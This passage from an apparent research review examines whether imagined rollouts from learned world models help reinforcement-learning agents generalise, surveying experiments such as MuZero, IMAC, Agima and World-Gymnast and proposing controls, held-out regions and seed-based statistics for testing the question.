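Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much search contributes during training and at test time. Across tasks that included Go, Atari games and simulated robots, a version that used its model only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7% of full MuZero's score. Searching during training raised this to 90.3%, and searching at test time added the rest. Search at test time made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

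Generalisation was tested in Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pac-Man with randomly generated mazes. Agents were trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then placed in new ones with different limits on how much they could search. Nothing else about each trained agent changed, so the test isolates the effect of decision-time planning.

With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, then dropped sharply. With the game's simulator as a perfect model, search helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. Scores still levelled off far below what an agent could achieve by training on the test mazes, and by 3,125 simulations they were falling too.

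The simulator makes no prediction errors, so this second drop must come from the policy and value function that guide the search. Their weakness was clearer with breadth-first search, which tries every action instead of concentrating on those the policy favours. When Hamrick and colleagues switched to it, scores collapsed, even with the simulator. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, trying each action once and choosing the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy with no search. The value function was probably wrong about actions the policy rarely took, as Voelcker and colleagues later found for value functions in robot control.

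Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning alone does not produce strong generalisation. Search can't fully make up for a policy and value function that fail in a new maze, and the agent may not need a model if both succeed. The maze test doesn't show whether training with a model helps the policy itself to generalise, because every agent tested had trained with one.

### The benefit of learning a model without using it

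Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent that had no model but used the same network, code and replay method. They trained each agent on 500 levels from Procgen, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and tested it on others. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), MuZero averaged 0.50 on the new levels and the Q-learning agent averaged 0.36.

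The Q-learning agent's score rose to 0.45 when it also learned a five-step model like MuZero's. Learning to predict therefore accounts for about two thirds of MuZero's lead, presumably because it gives the network a better internal representation of the game. The remaining 0.05 may come from planning, although the two agents also differed in how they explored and updated their value estimates.

MuZero gained more when its model was trained to predict other things besides rewards, values and the policy. Reconstructing the image raised the score to 0.57, recognising which frame follows the current one raised it to 0.63, and predicting its own future representation raised it to 0.64. This fits Young and colleagues' suspicion that a model which predicts only rewards and values misses some of the benefit. In the game Chaser, MuZero's representation kept the character's exact position only for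 the current frame, while the version that reconstructed images kept it for several steps ahead.

Agents with the extra targets generally did better on new levels than ordinary MuZero agents with the same training score, so faster learning does not explain these gains. The extra targets barely helped when agents trained on only 10 levels, but they helped a lot with 100 or more.

New tasks were much harder than new levels. Anand and colleagues trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks from Meta-World, a suite of robot-arm tasks, and tested them on others without further training. After training on 10 tasks, MuZero succeeded on new ones 26.5% of the time and Q-learning 6.8%. After 45, MuZero succeeded 17.7% of the time and Q-learning 10.8%. On the training tasks themselves, MuZero's success rate was 97.6% with 10 tasks and 77.2% with 45. Reconstructing images made little difference to its success on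 new tasks. One likely reason for the weak transfer is that a new task has a new reward, which the agent has to discover even if it can already predict how the arm and the objects move.

### Practice in a model of 200 levels

The agents in *Imagined Autocurricula* practised only on imagined rollouts. The method, IMAC, trains a diffusion model on a million recorded transitions from expert, mediocre and random play on 200 levels of a Procgen game. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and has a randomly chosen length. Half the time, IMAC returns to starting states from which the agent recently did better than its value function predicted, since the agent seems to have more to learn there. The final test uses levels outside those 200.

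The comparison agents learned from recorded play without a model. The table shows average scores on the new levels for plain imitation of the recordings, for the best of three methods that learn values from them (CQL, IQL and BCQ), and for imagined rollouts with and without the prioritised starting states:

| Game | Imitation | Best value learner | Imagined rollouts, random starts | IMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
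| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.12 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.22 | 3.29 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 2.35 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.03 | 1.98 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 2.21 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 0.44 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 0.50 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

IMAC beat the best of the six methods without a model by 17% to 47%, depending on the game. But with random starts, imagined rollouts did only about as well as imitation, except in Maze, where they had a modest lead. They beat the value learners in every game, usually by a wide margin, and this is the closest these results come to a comparison with replay. But imitation also beat the value learners without using a model, so the margin may be due more to how badly value learners cope with Procgen than to what the rollouts added.

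Most of IMAC's lead therefore comes from choosing where to start its imagined rollouts. An agent that replays recorded episodes could also prioritise its starting points, and testing such an agent would show whether this curriculum needs imagined rollouts.

IMAC starts no rollouts in test levels, so its policy has to generalise to them without imagined practice there. Young and colleagues' agents failed to generalise to test mazes they had no data from, but they had trained on only eight complete layouts. IMAC's 200 training levels probably help, since Anand and colleagues found that variety improves generalisation.

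### Imagined images in place of real ones

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) tests imagination at decision time. Its system, Agima, is a single network that handles text and images. It proposes an action, generates an image of the expected result, and uses that image to choose the next action. It learned this from examples of expert play that pair each action with the real image of its outcome.

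The tests were harder than the training tasks in all four environments. Agima trained on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes and was tested on puzzles with four. In a version of Pacman, the test grid was 12×12 instead of 9×9, with more food and a closer ghost. The test mazes were larger than the training ones, and in Push-T the block started farther from the centre. The main comparison model started from the same network and trained on the same task data, but it learned to predict only actions.

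In the main test, both models planned five moves at a time and saw the real board only after carrying them out. Agima solved 40% of the four-box puzzles and the action-only model 2%. To find out whether the content of the imagined images mattered, the researchers replaced them with other images while Agima was planning. The last row of the table comes from a separate test in which Agima saw the real result of every move. All figures are success rates in per cent:

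| Images available while planning | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (action-only model) | 2 | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| Agima's own predictions | 40 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Blank images | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| The last real image, repeated | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| True images of the planned moves' results | 43 | 81 | 69 | 47 |
| Real image after every move | 47 | 84 | 62 | 42 |

Agima clearly relies on what its images show. Its collapse with blank or repeated images slightly overstates this reliance, because Agima had always received informative images in training, and useless ones may confuse it as well as deprive it of information. In the maze, it did worse with them than the model with no images. The true images are better evidence because they are the kind of input Agima trained on. With them, success rose sharply in three of the four environments, but by only three points in Sokoban.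 Agima's predictions for four boxes were therefore almost as useful as the true images, even though it had trained on two boxes, which is good evidence that its model generalised.

It is less clear that imagination made the agent better at hard puzzles. Agima solved 47% of the four-box puzzles when it could see the real board after every move, so its imagined images mainly made up for not seeing the real one. Much of the gap between 40% and 2% reflects how hard it is to choose five moves without seeing their effects. Testing an action-only model that also saw the board after every move would show how much of the transfer from two boxes to four depends on imagination.

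Predicting images also gave Agima an extra training signal, which had helped Anand and colleagues' Q-learning agent even without planning. One action-only model did better than Agima when both saw the real maze after every three moves. Qwen3-VL-8B, a different network fine-tuned on the same task data to predict only actions, succeeded in 85% of mazes, compared with 59% for Agima.

Besides replacing observation, imagination could let an agent compare plans before committing to one. *Train an Imaginative Agent* tested this on Sokoban puzzles where a legal push can make the puzzle unsolvable several moves later. The agents planned the whole solution without seeing the real board again. One version of Agima had learned to imagine two complete plans and choose between them, while another imagined only one. The two-plan version solved 60% of the two-box puzzles, compared with 22% for the one-plan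 version. Its advantage faded as the puzzles moved further from the training data. With three boxes it solved 48%, compared with 39% for the one-plan version, and with four it solved 24%, compared with 27%.

The version that compared plans was also trained on more of the environment. Its training examples came from the same expert games, but they included images of what would have followed from moves the expert did not make. Some of its advantage may come from these extra outcomes rather than from comparing plans.

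The researchers further trained several versions by reinforcement learning on three-box puzzles, with a reward only for solving the puzzle. The action-only model improved from almost no successes to about 15% in training but stayed near zero on the harder test puzzles. The versions that imagined improved both in training and on the harder puzzles, including those with four boxes. This suggests that what they learned transferred better, although the action-only model had started with so few successes that it had little to learn from.

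### Robots trained in a video model

In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice in a video model carries over to a real robot arm. They started with a policy that acts on images and written instructions and that had learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on imagined videos of up to 40 steps, with GPT-4o judging from the frames whether the robot had completed the task.

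This training covered 17 tabletop tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. The real-robot test used four other tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent for the original policy and for three ways of training it further:

| Task | Original policy | Imitating imagined successes | Reinforcement learning in a simulator | Reinforcement learning in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 30 | 34 | 58 |
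| Close the drawer | 62 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4 | 10 | 32 | 72 |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8 | 17 | 40 | 78 |

The imitation agent is a useful control because it generated as many imagined steps as the reinforcement learner. It kept the rollouts that GPT-4o judged successful and trained on them together with real demonstrations, but it gained little, so access to imagined experience was not enough by itself. The simulator agent had an apparent advantage because it had practised on digital copies of the four test tasks. But it also received partial rewards for steps such as grasping an object, so its lower scores don't come only from differences between the simulator and the video model.

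Some of the test tasks resembled the training tasks more than others did. Several of the 17 training tasks involved picking up an eggplant, and one involved putting a cup into a sink, but none involved a drawer. The large gains came on the two eggplant tasks. Of the two drawer tasks, the success rate rose by 18 points on one and did not change on the other, though the original policy was already better at these and had less room to improve.

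Earlier training may also have covered much of what the robot faced in the test. The video model was trained on Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings. The original policy was trained on the same collection and then on BridgeData V2, whose tasks resemble those in the real-robot test. The experiment therefore shows that imagined practice can improve performance on tasks left out of that practice, but those tasks may not have been new to the model or the policy.

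Sharma and colleagues also varied the imagined training by adding distracting objects to the starting images, writing four new instructions for existing scenes, or adding five tasks. Success rose from 74% to between 78% and 81%. But they measured success inside the video model, where a policy that exploits the model's errors would also score well. The test used new starting images of the original 17 tasks, so it does not show how well the policy followed the new instructions.

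### Does it matter when the agent imagines?

In a new level, decision-time planning can start from the agent's current state, while background planning usually starts from stored states. In Zhao's comparison, agents that searched at decision time did better. AnyGoal's planners also reached many new goals by planning at decision time, although they did worse when the goal required contact.

Part of the advantage in Zhao's comparison may come from an attention mechanism that limited the searching agent's model to a few relevant objects at a time. Zhao credits this mechanism with a significant improvement outside the training tasks. Zhao also notes that most agents that use a generative model to propose target states accept the proposals without checking them, even when the states are impossible to reach. Training a separate network to reject unreachable targets improved several kinds of planning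 agent.

Search also has a weakness that a better model can't remove. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward and every other action traps it for good. If there are A actions and the agent imagines m random sequences of n steps, its chance of finding one that avoids the trap is

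1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions and 1,000 sequences, the chance is about 63% for three steps but only one in 10 million for ten. The model and the value function in this example are both perfect. An agent that simply followed the value function would move forward every time.

In practice, agents use a learned policy to suggest promising action sequences and a learned value function to evaluate the states where they end. This makes search possible, but errors in the value function can affect the results. Chang and colleagues added a three-step search to MR.Q, an agent that learns a model only to improve its representation. Its average score on the Gym robots, relative to a standard algorithm, fell from 1.46 to 0.67. TD-MPC2, an agent designed around search, had a similarly accurate model and usually did better with search in DeepMind Control. Model error therefore does not explain the difference.

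The cause was a mismatch similar to the one that arises with untried actions. The search chose the actions stored in the replay buffer, but the value targets used actions from the policy, so the value estimates became too high. When Chang and colleagues gave the agent ten value functions and used the lowest estimate, both in training and during search, its Gym score rose to 1.54. RAVL also uses the lowest of several value estimates for states at the end of imagined rollouts.

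These agents were tested on the same tasks they were trained on, so the result does not measure generalisation. It supports what Hamrick and colleagues found with MuZero, that a search is limited by the accuracy of the values it relies on. Those values are likely to be less accurate in a new environment, where the agent most needs the search.

Another option is to keep training the policy on rollouts that start from the new situation. Sharma and colleagues gave their system only the first image and the instruction from a real test scene, then trained the policy on rollouts imagined from that image. Success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100% without more real practice. Similarly, one real starting state had been enough in Young and colleagues' mazes. However, Sharma and colleagues' policy became so specialised that it generally got worse at the other tasks.

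## Which controls separate generalisation from refinement of visited states?

None of the experiments described so far includes every control needed to show why imagined rollouts helped. Young and colleagues came closest, by withholding chosen transitions and matching updates. But they did not test rollouts with random actions, a nearest-neighbour model, or a learned model combined with the true rewards. A fuller test would go in this order:

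1. Fix the dataset, or log every state and action the agents experience.
2. Choose the held-out region before training any agent.
3. Check that the region really is new, using visit counts, nearest neighbours or joint density.
4. Train every version of the agent (each arm of the experiment) on the same data, with equal tuning.
5. Score visited and held-out states separately, with learning and decision-time planning switched off.

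### Why online training confounds the question

An agent that trains online chooses its own data. Suppose imagined rollouts only speed up learning in states the agent already knows. The agent then becomes competent sooner, gets further into the environment and collects real transitions there. At test time, it does well in states that a replay agent has hardly seen, and its learning curve looks the same as if the model had generalised.

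A fixed dataset removes this problem, but researchers still have to choose which agent collects it. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced the tandem design, in which a passive agent trains on another agent's batches. Chen and colleagues later applied this design to world models. A comparison of replay with imagined rollouts should use passive agents for both. Researchers could let one agent of each kind collect a dataset, then train passive agents of both kinds on each dataset. If the agent with the model does better in the held-out region with both datasets, better data collection can't be the reason.

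The 2021 paper also describes a "forked" version, which copies a partly trained agent, freezes one copy to collect data and trains the other on that data. If a second training copy were added, one could train on replay and the other on imagined rollouts, both starting from identical weights.

Some questions require online training, which makes a log of each agent's real visits essential. Every agent should be tested on the same states, and none of the agents should have visited any of them. Testing each agent on the states missing from its own log would not give a fair comparison, because those states differ between agents. For example, a good agent may have left only dead ends unvisited, while a poor one may never have seen the goal.

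If a locked door keeps agents out of the region during training, the model will learn that the door is locked, and its rollouts will stop there too. It is better to end the episode just before the agent crosses the boundary, discard the crossing, and treat the ending as a time limit so that the agent doesn't learn to expect no future reward from the boundary.

Online comparisons should also give every agent the same number of real steps. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that spends 9,999 steps of its first episode learning a model, while another reaches the goal in 100 steps. On a graph of performance by episode, the first agent would seem to learn much faster from its second episode on, although it has had about a hundred times as much experience.

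### Choosing the region and checking that it is new

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, call a state reachable if at least one policy could encounter it during training, and unreachable otherwise. A test of imagined rollouts should hold out a region that is unreachable in the real training data but that the model can reach from a stored state. If the model can't reach the region, rollouts can't provide practice there, and the test repeats the case in Young and colleagues' maze experiment where every agent failed.

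In a small environment, researchers can check novelty by counting visits to each state. Every held-out state should have a count of zero. Counting state-action pairs also identifies untried actions in visited states, and these provide a milder test of generalisation.

In a continuous environment, where exact counts are useless, distances can replace them. To select familiar robot commands for one of their tests, Nam and colleagues accepted a command if its distance to its 20 nearest neighbours in the data was below a cut-off. They set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the same distance for commands they had set aside from the dataset. Reversing the rule gives a test for novelty, in which a state is new if its distance exceeds the cut-off. About 5% of ordinary data will also exceed it, so the useful figure is how much more often the held-out states do.

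The distance between two states depends on how the experimenter scales each variable, and states that are close together can still differ in important ways. For example, two positions on opposite sides of a thin wall are close together, but a move that works from one may fail from the other.

A joint density check can detect unfamiliar combinations of familiar values, but it becomes less reliable as the number of variables grows. In AnyGoal, the vectors of actions and states contain between 4 and 33 numbers. Nam and colleagues set the density threshold using the same vectors they used to estimate the density. Each of those vectors raises the estimate at its own location, so a new vector from the same source may fall below the threshold without being unusual. Running the check on training data held out from the density estimate would show how often this happens.

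### The comparison arms

The full agent trains on rollouts from a learned model, starting from stored states and using the current policy's actions. Each of the other arms changes one thing:

| Arm | What changes | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with matched updates | The agent trains only on stored transitions | More computation on the same experience |
| Confined rollouts | Rollouts stop before any state-action pair that is not in the data | Benefits of model-generated data that don't require leaving the data |
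| Random-action rollouts | Random actions replace the policy's | Variety or novelty alone |
| Perfect model | The true dynamics and rewards replace the predictions | Prediction errors as the cause of any shortfall |
| Lookup or nearest-neighbour model | The model copies the outcomes of stored transitions | Copying from similar experience |
| Features only | The agent learns the model but generates no rollouts | A better internal representation |
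| True reward function | True rewards replace predicted ones, but the learned dynamics stay | Helpful errors in the predicted rewards |

The replay arm needs as many updates as the imagination arm, but this can put it at a disadvantage. Voelcker and colleagues found that too many updates on old data can make a critic overestimate values. The replay arm should therefore also run with whatever number of updates works best for it.

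Confined rollouts use the same learned model as the full agent, so any side effects of training on the model's output, such as slightly smoothed targets, apply to both. If the full agent does better, it is probably because its rollouts reach states outside the data. But confined rollouts will also be shorter on average, and length has its own effects. A further arm could control for this by cutting ordinary rollouts at random to the same lengths. All these arms should generate the same total number of imagined transitions.

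An agent can also improve in a region that neither its data nor its rollouts enter. Weltevrede and colleagues showed this with DQN in Four Rooms, a grid world where the agent's starting position, the goal and the doorways vary. They added to the replay buffer a small share of random transitions from the training layouts. Success hardly changed in those layouts but rose slightly in new ones.

A cross-shaped grid illustrates why training on every reachable state can help an agent generalise. The agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre, and each starting point has its own background colour. If the agent trains only on the best routes, the colour perfectly predicts the correct action, so the agent may learn to follow the colour and then fail on a new background. If it trains on every reachable state, the colour no longer predicts the action, because the agent sees each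 colour with different correct actions in different states.

Imagined rollouts could improve an agent's performance in a held-out region by adding variety outside it. To test this, researchers could let rollouts enter any unvisited state except those in the region. If the agent still improves in the region, its value function or policy has generalised better because of wider practice elsewhere.

Random-action rollouts are informative only if the researchers record which states they reach. In MAD-TD, replacing the policy's actions with random ones removed most of the benefit, but those rollouts lasted a single step. Over ten steps, random actions may hardly ever reach the held-out region. A poor score would then reflect which states the rollouts reached as much as how the agent chose its actions.

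The perfect model is a reference point, but it does not set an upper limit on performance. Learned models beat it in PanFlute by smoothing the reward, and Sims and colleagues found that offline methods can collapse under the true dynamics when rollouts are short. If the perfect model does no better than replay in the held-out region, the problem lies in the rollouts or the learning algorithm, and a better learned model is unlikely to solve it.

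A lookup model can only repeat stored transitions, so it should do about as well as replay. A nearest-neighbour model's results depend on what it copies. Suppose an agent at position 12 moves right, and the closest stored example went from 10 to 11. Copying the next state wrongly predicts 11, while copying the change correctly predicts 13. Both versions are worth running, since the second contains an assumption that helps it generalise.

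The features-only arm matters because learning to predict can improve an agent that never uses its predictions, as it did for Anand and colleagues' Q-learning agent. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a similar control to test a method for predicting the situations in which a trained agent will fail. The control applies a simple classifier to the world model's representation of the starting configuration, without imagining the episode. Failure predictions generally improved as the method imagined more of the episode, but for a humanoid robot they depended more on the initial representation.

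The arm with the true reward function gives the agent correct rewards for held-out states, which it could otherwise only have guessed, so the fair comparison is with the full agent rather than with replay. If held-out success falls when the true rewards replace the predicted ones, errors in the predictions were raising it, and if it rises, they were lowering it.

### Model error, value error and success

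A success rate alone can't show how the agent improved, so the test needs three measurements, each taken separately for visited and held-out states.

- **Model error:** Researchers reset the simulator to a chosen state, take a chosen action and compare the real outcome with the prediction. They then repeat this for longer sequences, since a rollout of ten steps needs more than one good prediction.
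- **Value error:** They start from the same state and action, follow the agent's policy to the end of the episode, and compare the average return with the critic's estimate. Unlike the simulator test in MAD-TD, this measures the error directly.
- **Success:** They start the agent inside the region and record how often it completes the task.

All arms should be tested on the same states. Chen and colleagues measured model error along each agent's own test episodes, which shows the errors each agent encountered but can't show which model was more accurate overall, because the agents visited different states.

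The three measurements can give conflicting results. In Four Rooms, the random transitions that improved success in new layouts also increased the average value error in the training layouts. Weltevrede and colleagues attribute the increase to inaccurate targets, and they got better results from a method that widened the agent's experience while keeping value errors low. AnyGoal's planners also sometimes succeeded despite poor predictions.

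### Equal tuning and pretraining leakage

An agent with a model has more settings to adjust, including the rollout length and the share of imagined data. If researchers try 60 combinations of settings for the model-based agent but use default settings for the replay agent, the comparison favours the model. Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of combinations for every algorithm. In one of their examples, DQN with settings from another environment performed much worse than a supposedly new algorithm on a lunar landing task, but improved greatly once they tuned it for that task. Rainbow similarly improved against SimPLe after van Hasselt and colleagues adjusted it.

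Young and colleagues tuned their online agents evenly, trying 81 combinations of learning rate and exploration for each agent, with 30 seeds per combination. They left the model's learning rate at a default value.

Picking the best of many combinations also exaggerates its score. If all 81 were equally good, the top scorer would still appear about 2.4 standard errors better than it was. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning on several seeds and evaluating on separate ones. Patterson and colleagues also favour this two-stage approach over tuning by hand, but warn that the final interval does not account for the chance that the first stage chose the wrong settings.

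Tuning must not use the held-out states. Tuning only on visited states is not ideal either, since it may select the settings that are best for refinement. A compromise is to withhold a second, smaller region from the training data while tuning, then restore it for the final runs.

Pretraining can also leak information about the region. Two of the AnyGoal models use image encoders pretrained on other data, and the robot policy and video model in *World-Gymnast* had both learned from large collections of recordings. If the pretraining data contain the held-out situations, success there may come from those real examples. Researchers can search the pretraining data for these situations, give every experimental condition the same pretrained parts, and train one version from scratch. If they can't inspect the data, they can test the agent on objects with invented properties that no earlier dataset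 could contain.

### An invented example with ten rooms and ten objects

Imagine a house with ten rooms and ten objects. In each episode, a robot finds an object on the floor and has to put it on that room's shelf. The robot can also carry objects through doorways, so a rollout that starts with the lamp in the kitchen can continue with the lamp in the study.

Ten rooms and ten objects make 100 pairs. The data cover 70 of them thoroughly, and the other 30 are held out. To keep the split balanced, the researchers number the rooms and objects from 0 to 9 and hold out each pair whose sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. Every room then appears in the data with seven objects, and every object in seven rooms, so the held-out pairs are new only as combinations.

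All the results are invented:

| Arm | Success on visited pairs | Success on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with matched updates | 80% | 20% |
| Learned model | 85% | 55% |
| Rollouts confined to visited pairs | 85% | 22% |
| Perfect model | 90% | 88% |

On held-out pairs, success is 20% with replay, 55% with the learned model and 88% with the perfect model. The learned model therefore closes 35 of the 68 points between replay and the perfect model, or about half. When its rollouts have to stay within the 70 visited pairs, success drops from 55% to 22%, so 33 of the 35 points depend on leaving those pairs. Confined rollouts produce all of the 5-point gain on visited pairs, so that gain is refinement.

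Now suppose the agent had scored 92% on visited pairs and 22% on held-out ones. This would be a large amount of refinement with almost no generalisation. A single average could hide the difference. If 90% of the test episodes used visited pairs, this agent would score 85% overall, while the agent that had generalised would score 82%.

### Attaching uncertainty

These percentages mean little without a measure of how much they vary between runs. Suppose the researchers train every arm with 20 random seeds, and renumber the rooms and objects for each seed so that it has its own 30 held-out pairs. Within a seed, every arm gets the same split, the same data and the same test episodes. For each seed, the researchers subtract replay's held-out success from the model's. If the 20 differences have a mean of 35 points and a standard deviation of 15, the 95% confidence interval is

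35 ± 2.09 × 15/√20 = 35 ± 7

The multiplier 2.09 comes from the t-distribution for 20 seeds. With five seeds, it rises to 2.78. If the standard deviation is 15 for every comparison, the intervals are:

| Comparison on held-out pairs | Mean difference | 20 seeds | Five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model minus replay | 35 | 28 to 42 | 16 to 54 |
| Model minus confined rollouts | 33 | 26 to 40 | 14 to 52 |
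| Confined rollouts minus replay | 2 | −5 to 9 | −17 to 21 |

Five seeds would be enough to show that the model helps, because the effect is so large. However, the results from 20 seeds don't rule out a benefit from confined rollouts, since the interval includes a gain of 9 points.

Comparing the arms within each seed removes variation that they share, such as an unusually hard split. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses this design with 50 seeds, starting the random number generator in the same state for every variant within a seed. Sharing a seed may not be enough when the arms have different networks. Patterson and colleagues point out that an agent with an extra network for predicting the next state uses more random numbers when it starts up, so an environment that shares the generator will start differently. They recommend separate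 seeds for the agent and the environment.

The t-interval assumes that the differences are roughly bell-shaped, which may not hold if a few runs fail completely. The statistical bootstrap (unrelated to bootstrapping in value learning) makes fewer assumptions. Researchers draw 20 seeds at random from the 20 they have, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. They do this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure gives an interval for the share of the gap that the model closes, as long as researchers keep each seed's results from all the arms together when they resample.

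All the test episodes from one seed test the same trained agent, so they are not independent evidence in the way that seeds are. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) therefore resamples the seeds first and then the test items within each seed, and warns that its intervals are only approximate with three seeds. If every seed has the same 30 held-out pairs, a pair that is hard for one agent is probably hard for all of them. Resampling the pairs separately for each seed would average out that shared difficulty and make the interval too narrow. Each repetition of the resampling should instead draw one set of pairs and use it for every seed.

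The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look important by chance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for this, for example with the Bonferroni method, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of comparisons. With 20 seeds, correcting for the three comparisons in the table would widen each interval from about ±7 to ±9 points. Researchers can keep the number of comparisons small by naming the main ones before training.

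### How many seeds are enough?

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, showed reinforcement-learning researchers how to choose the number of seeds from the size of the effect they want to detect. For two unpaired arms, the usual formula is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ²

Here n is the number of seeds per arm, σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference. The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning after pretraining, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points. With that much variation, detecting a gain of 5 points requires 16 seeds per arm, a gain of 3 requires 44 and a gain of 2 requires 99.

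For paired differences, the formula has no leading 2, and σ is the standard deviation of the differences. In the room example, where this standard deviation is 15 points, detecting a 10-point effect would take about 18 seeds, and a 5-point effect about 71.

The formula can still mislead if failures are rare but severe. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs did very badly in PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task. A sample of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including none of these failures, which would make the algorithm look better and more consistent than it is. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in that case. They conclude that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims and that even 30 can be too few.

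More recent results also show that very small samples are unreliable. *CRAX* (2026) trained several algorithms with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95% interval shrank from about 90% of the mean score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and adding more seeds narrowed it little further. But on two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. *Position* (2024) calls for many more seeds in benchmark comparisons because it found that bootstrap intervals were unreliable with fewer than about 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment.

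These figures differ because the score distributions differ, so no single number of runs suits every experiment. A sensible procedure is to run a pilot, plot the individual runs and look for a cluster of failures before choosing the final number.

When each run is either correct or incorrect, a Wilson interval suits the proportion correct better than a t-interval. In Young and colleagues' small mazes, for example, a cell passed with at least 16 correct runs out of 30. The 95% Wilson interval for 16 out of 30 is 36% to 70%, so an agent that only just passed might have a true success rate below 50%.

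### What each pattern of results permits

With the intervals in hand, researchers can compare the arms on held-out states:

| Pattern | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The model improves success on visited states only | Refinement |
| Full rollouts improve held-out success and confined rollouts do not | The gain depends on imagined transitions outside the data |
| Full and confined rollouts improve held-out success equally | Training on model-generated data helped, but leaving the visited pairs was unnecessary |
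| The features-only arm matches the full agent | Learning the model helped, and the rollouts added nothing measurable |
| A nearest-neighbour model matches the learned one | Copying similar transitions was enough |
| Held-out success falls when true rewards replace predicted ones | Errors in the predicted rewards were helping |
| Model error is low in the region but success does not rise | The model generalised and the behaviour did not |
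| The perfect model does no better than replay, and both do badly | The rollouts miss the region or the algorithm can't use them |
| Replay already does as well as the perfect model | The value function generalises by itself, so the test leaves little room for a model to help |

Showing that an agent generalised through imagination requires the second pattern, accurate model predictions in the region, and a gain that remains when true rewards replace the predicted ones. If the agent succeeds despite poor predictions, the rollouts may have helped by adding useful noise or by encouraging a policy that happens to work there.

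Several patterns can occur together. In the room example, if a features-only arm reached 40% on held-out pairs, the features would account for 20 points of the model's 35-point gain and the rollouts for the other 15. The two contributions can't always be separated like this, because rollouts may help only once the agent has good features.

Concluding that two arms match requires a narrow confidence interval around zero for their difference, since a non-significant result may only mean there were too few seeds. Before training, the researchers should decide the largest difference they are willing to ignore. If they choose 3 points in the room example, they would need about 100 seeds just to narrow the interval to ±3.
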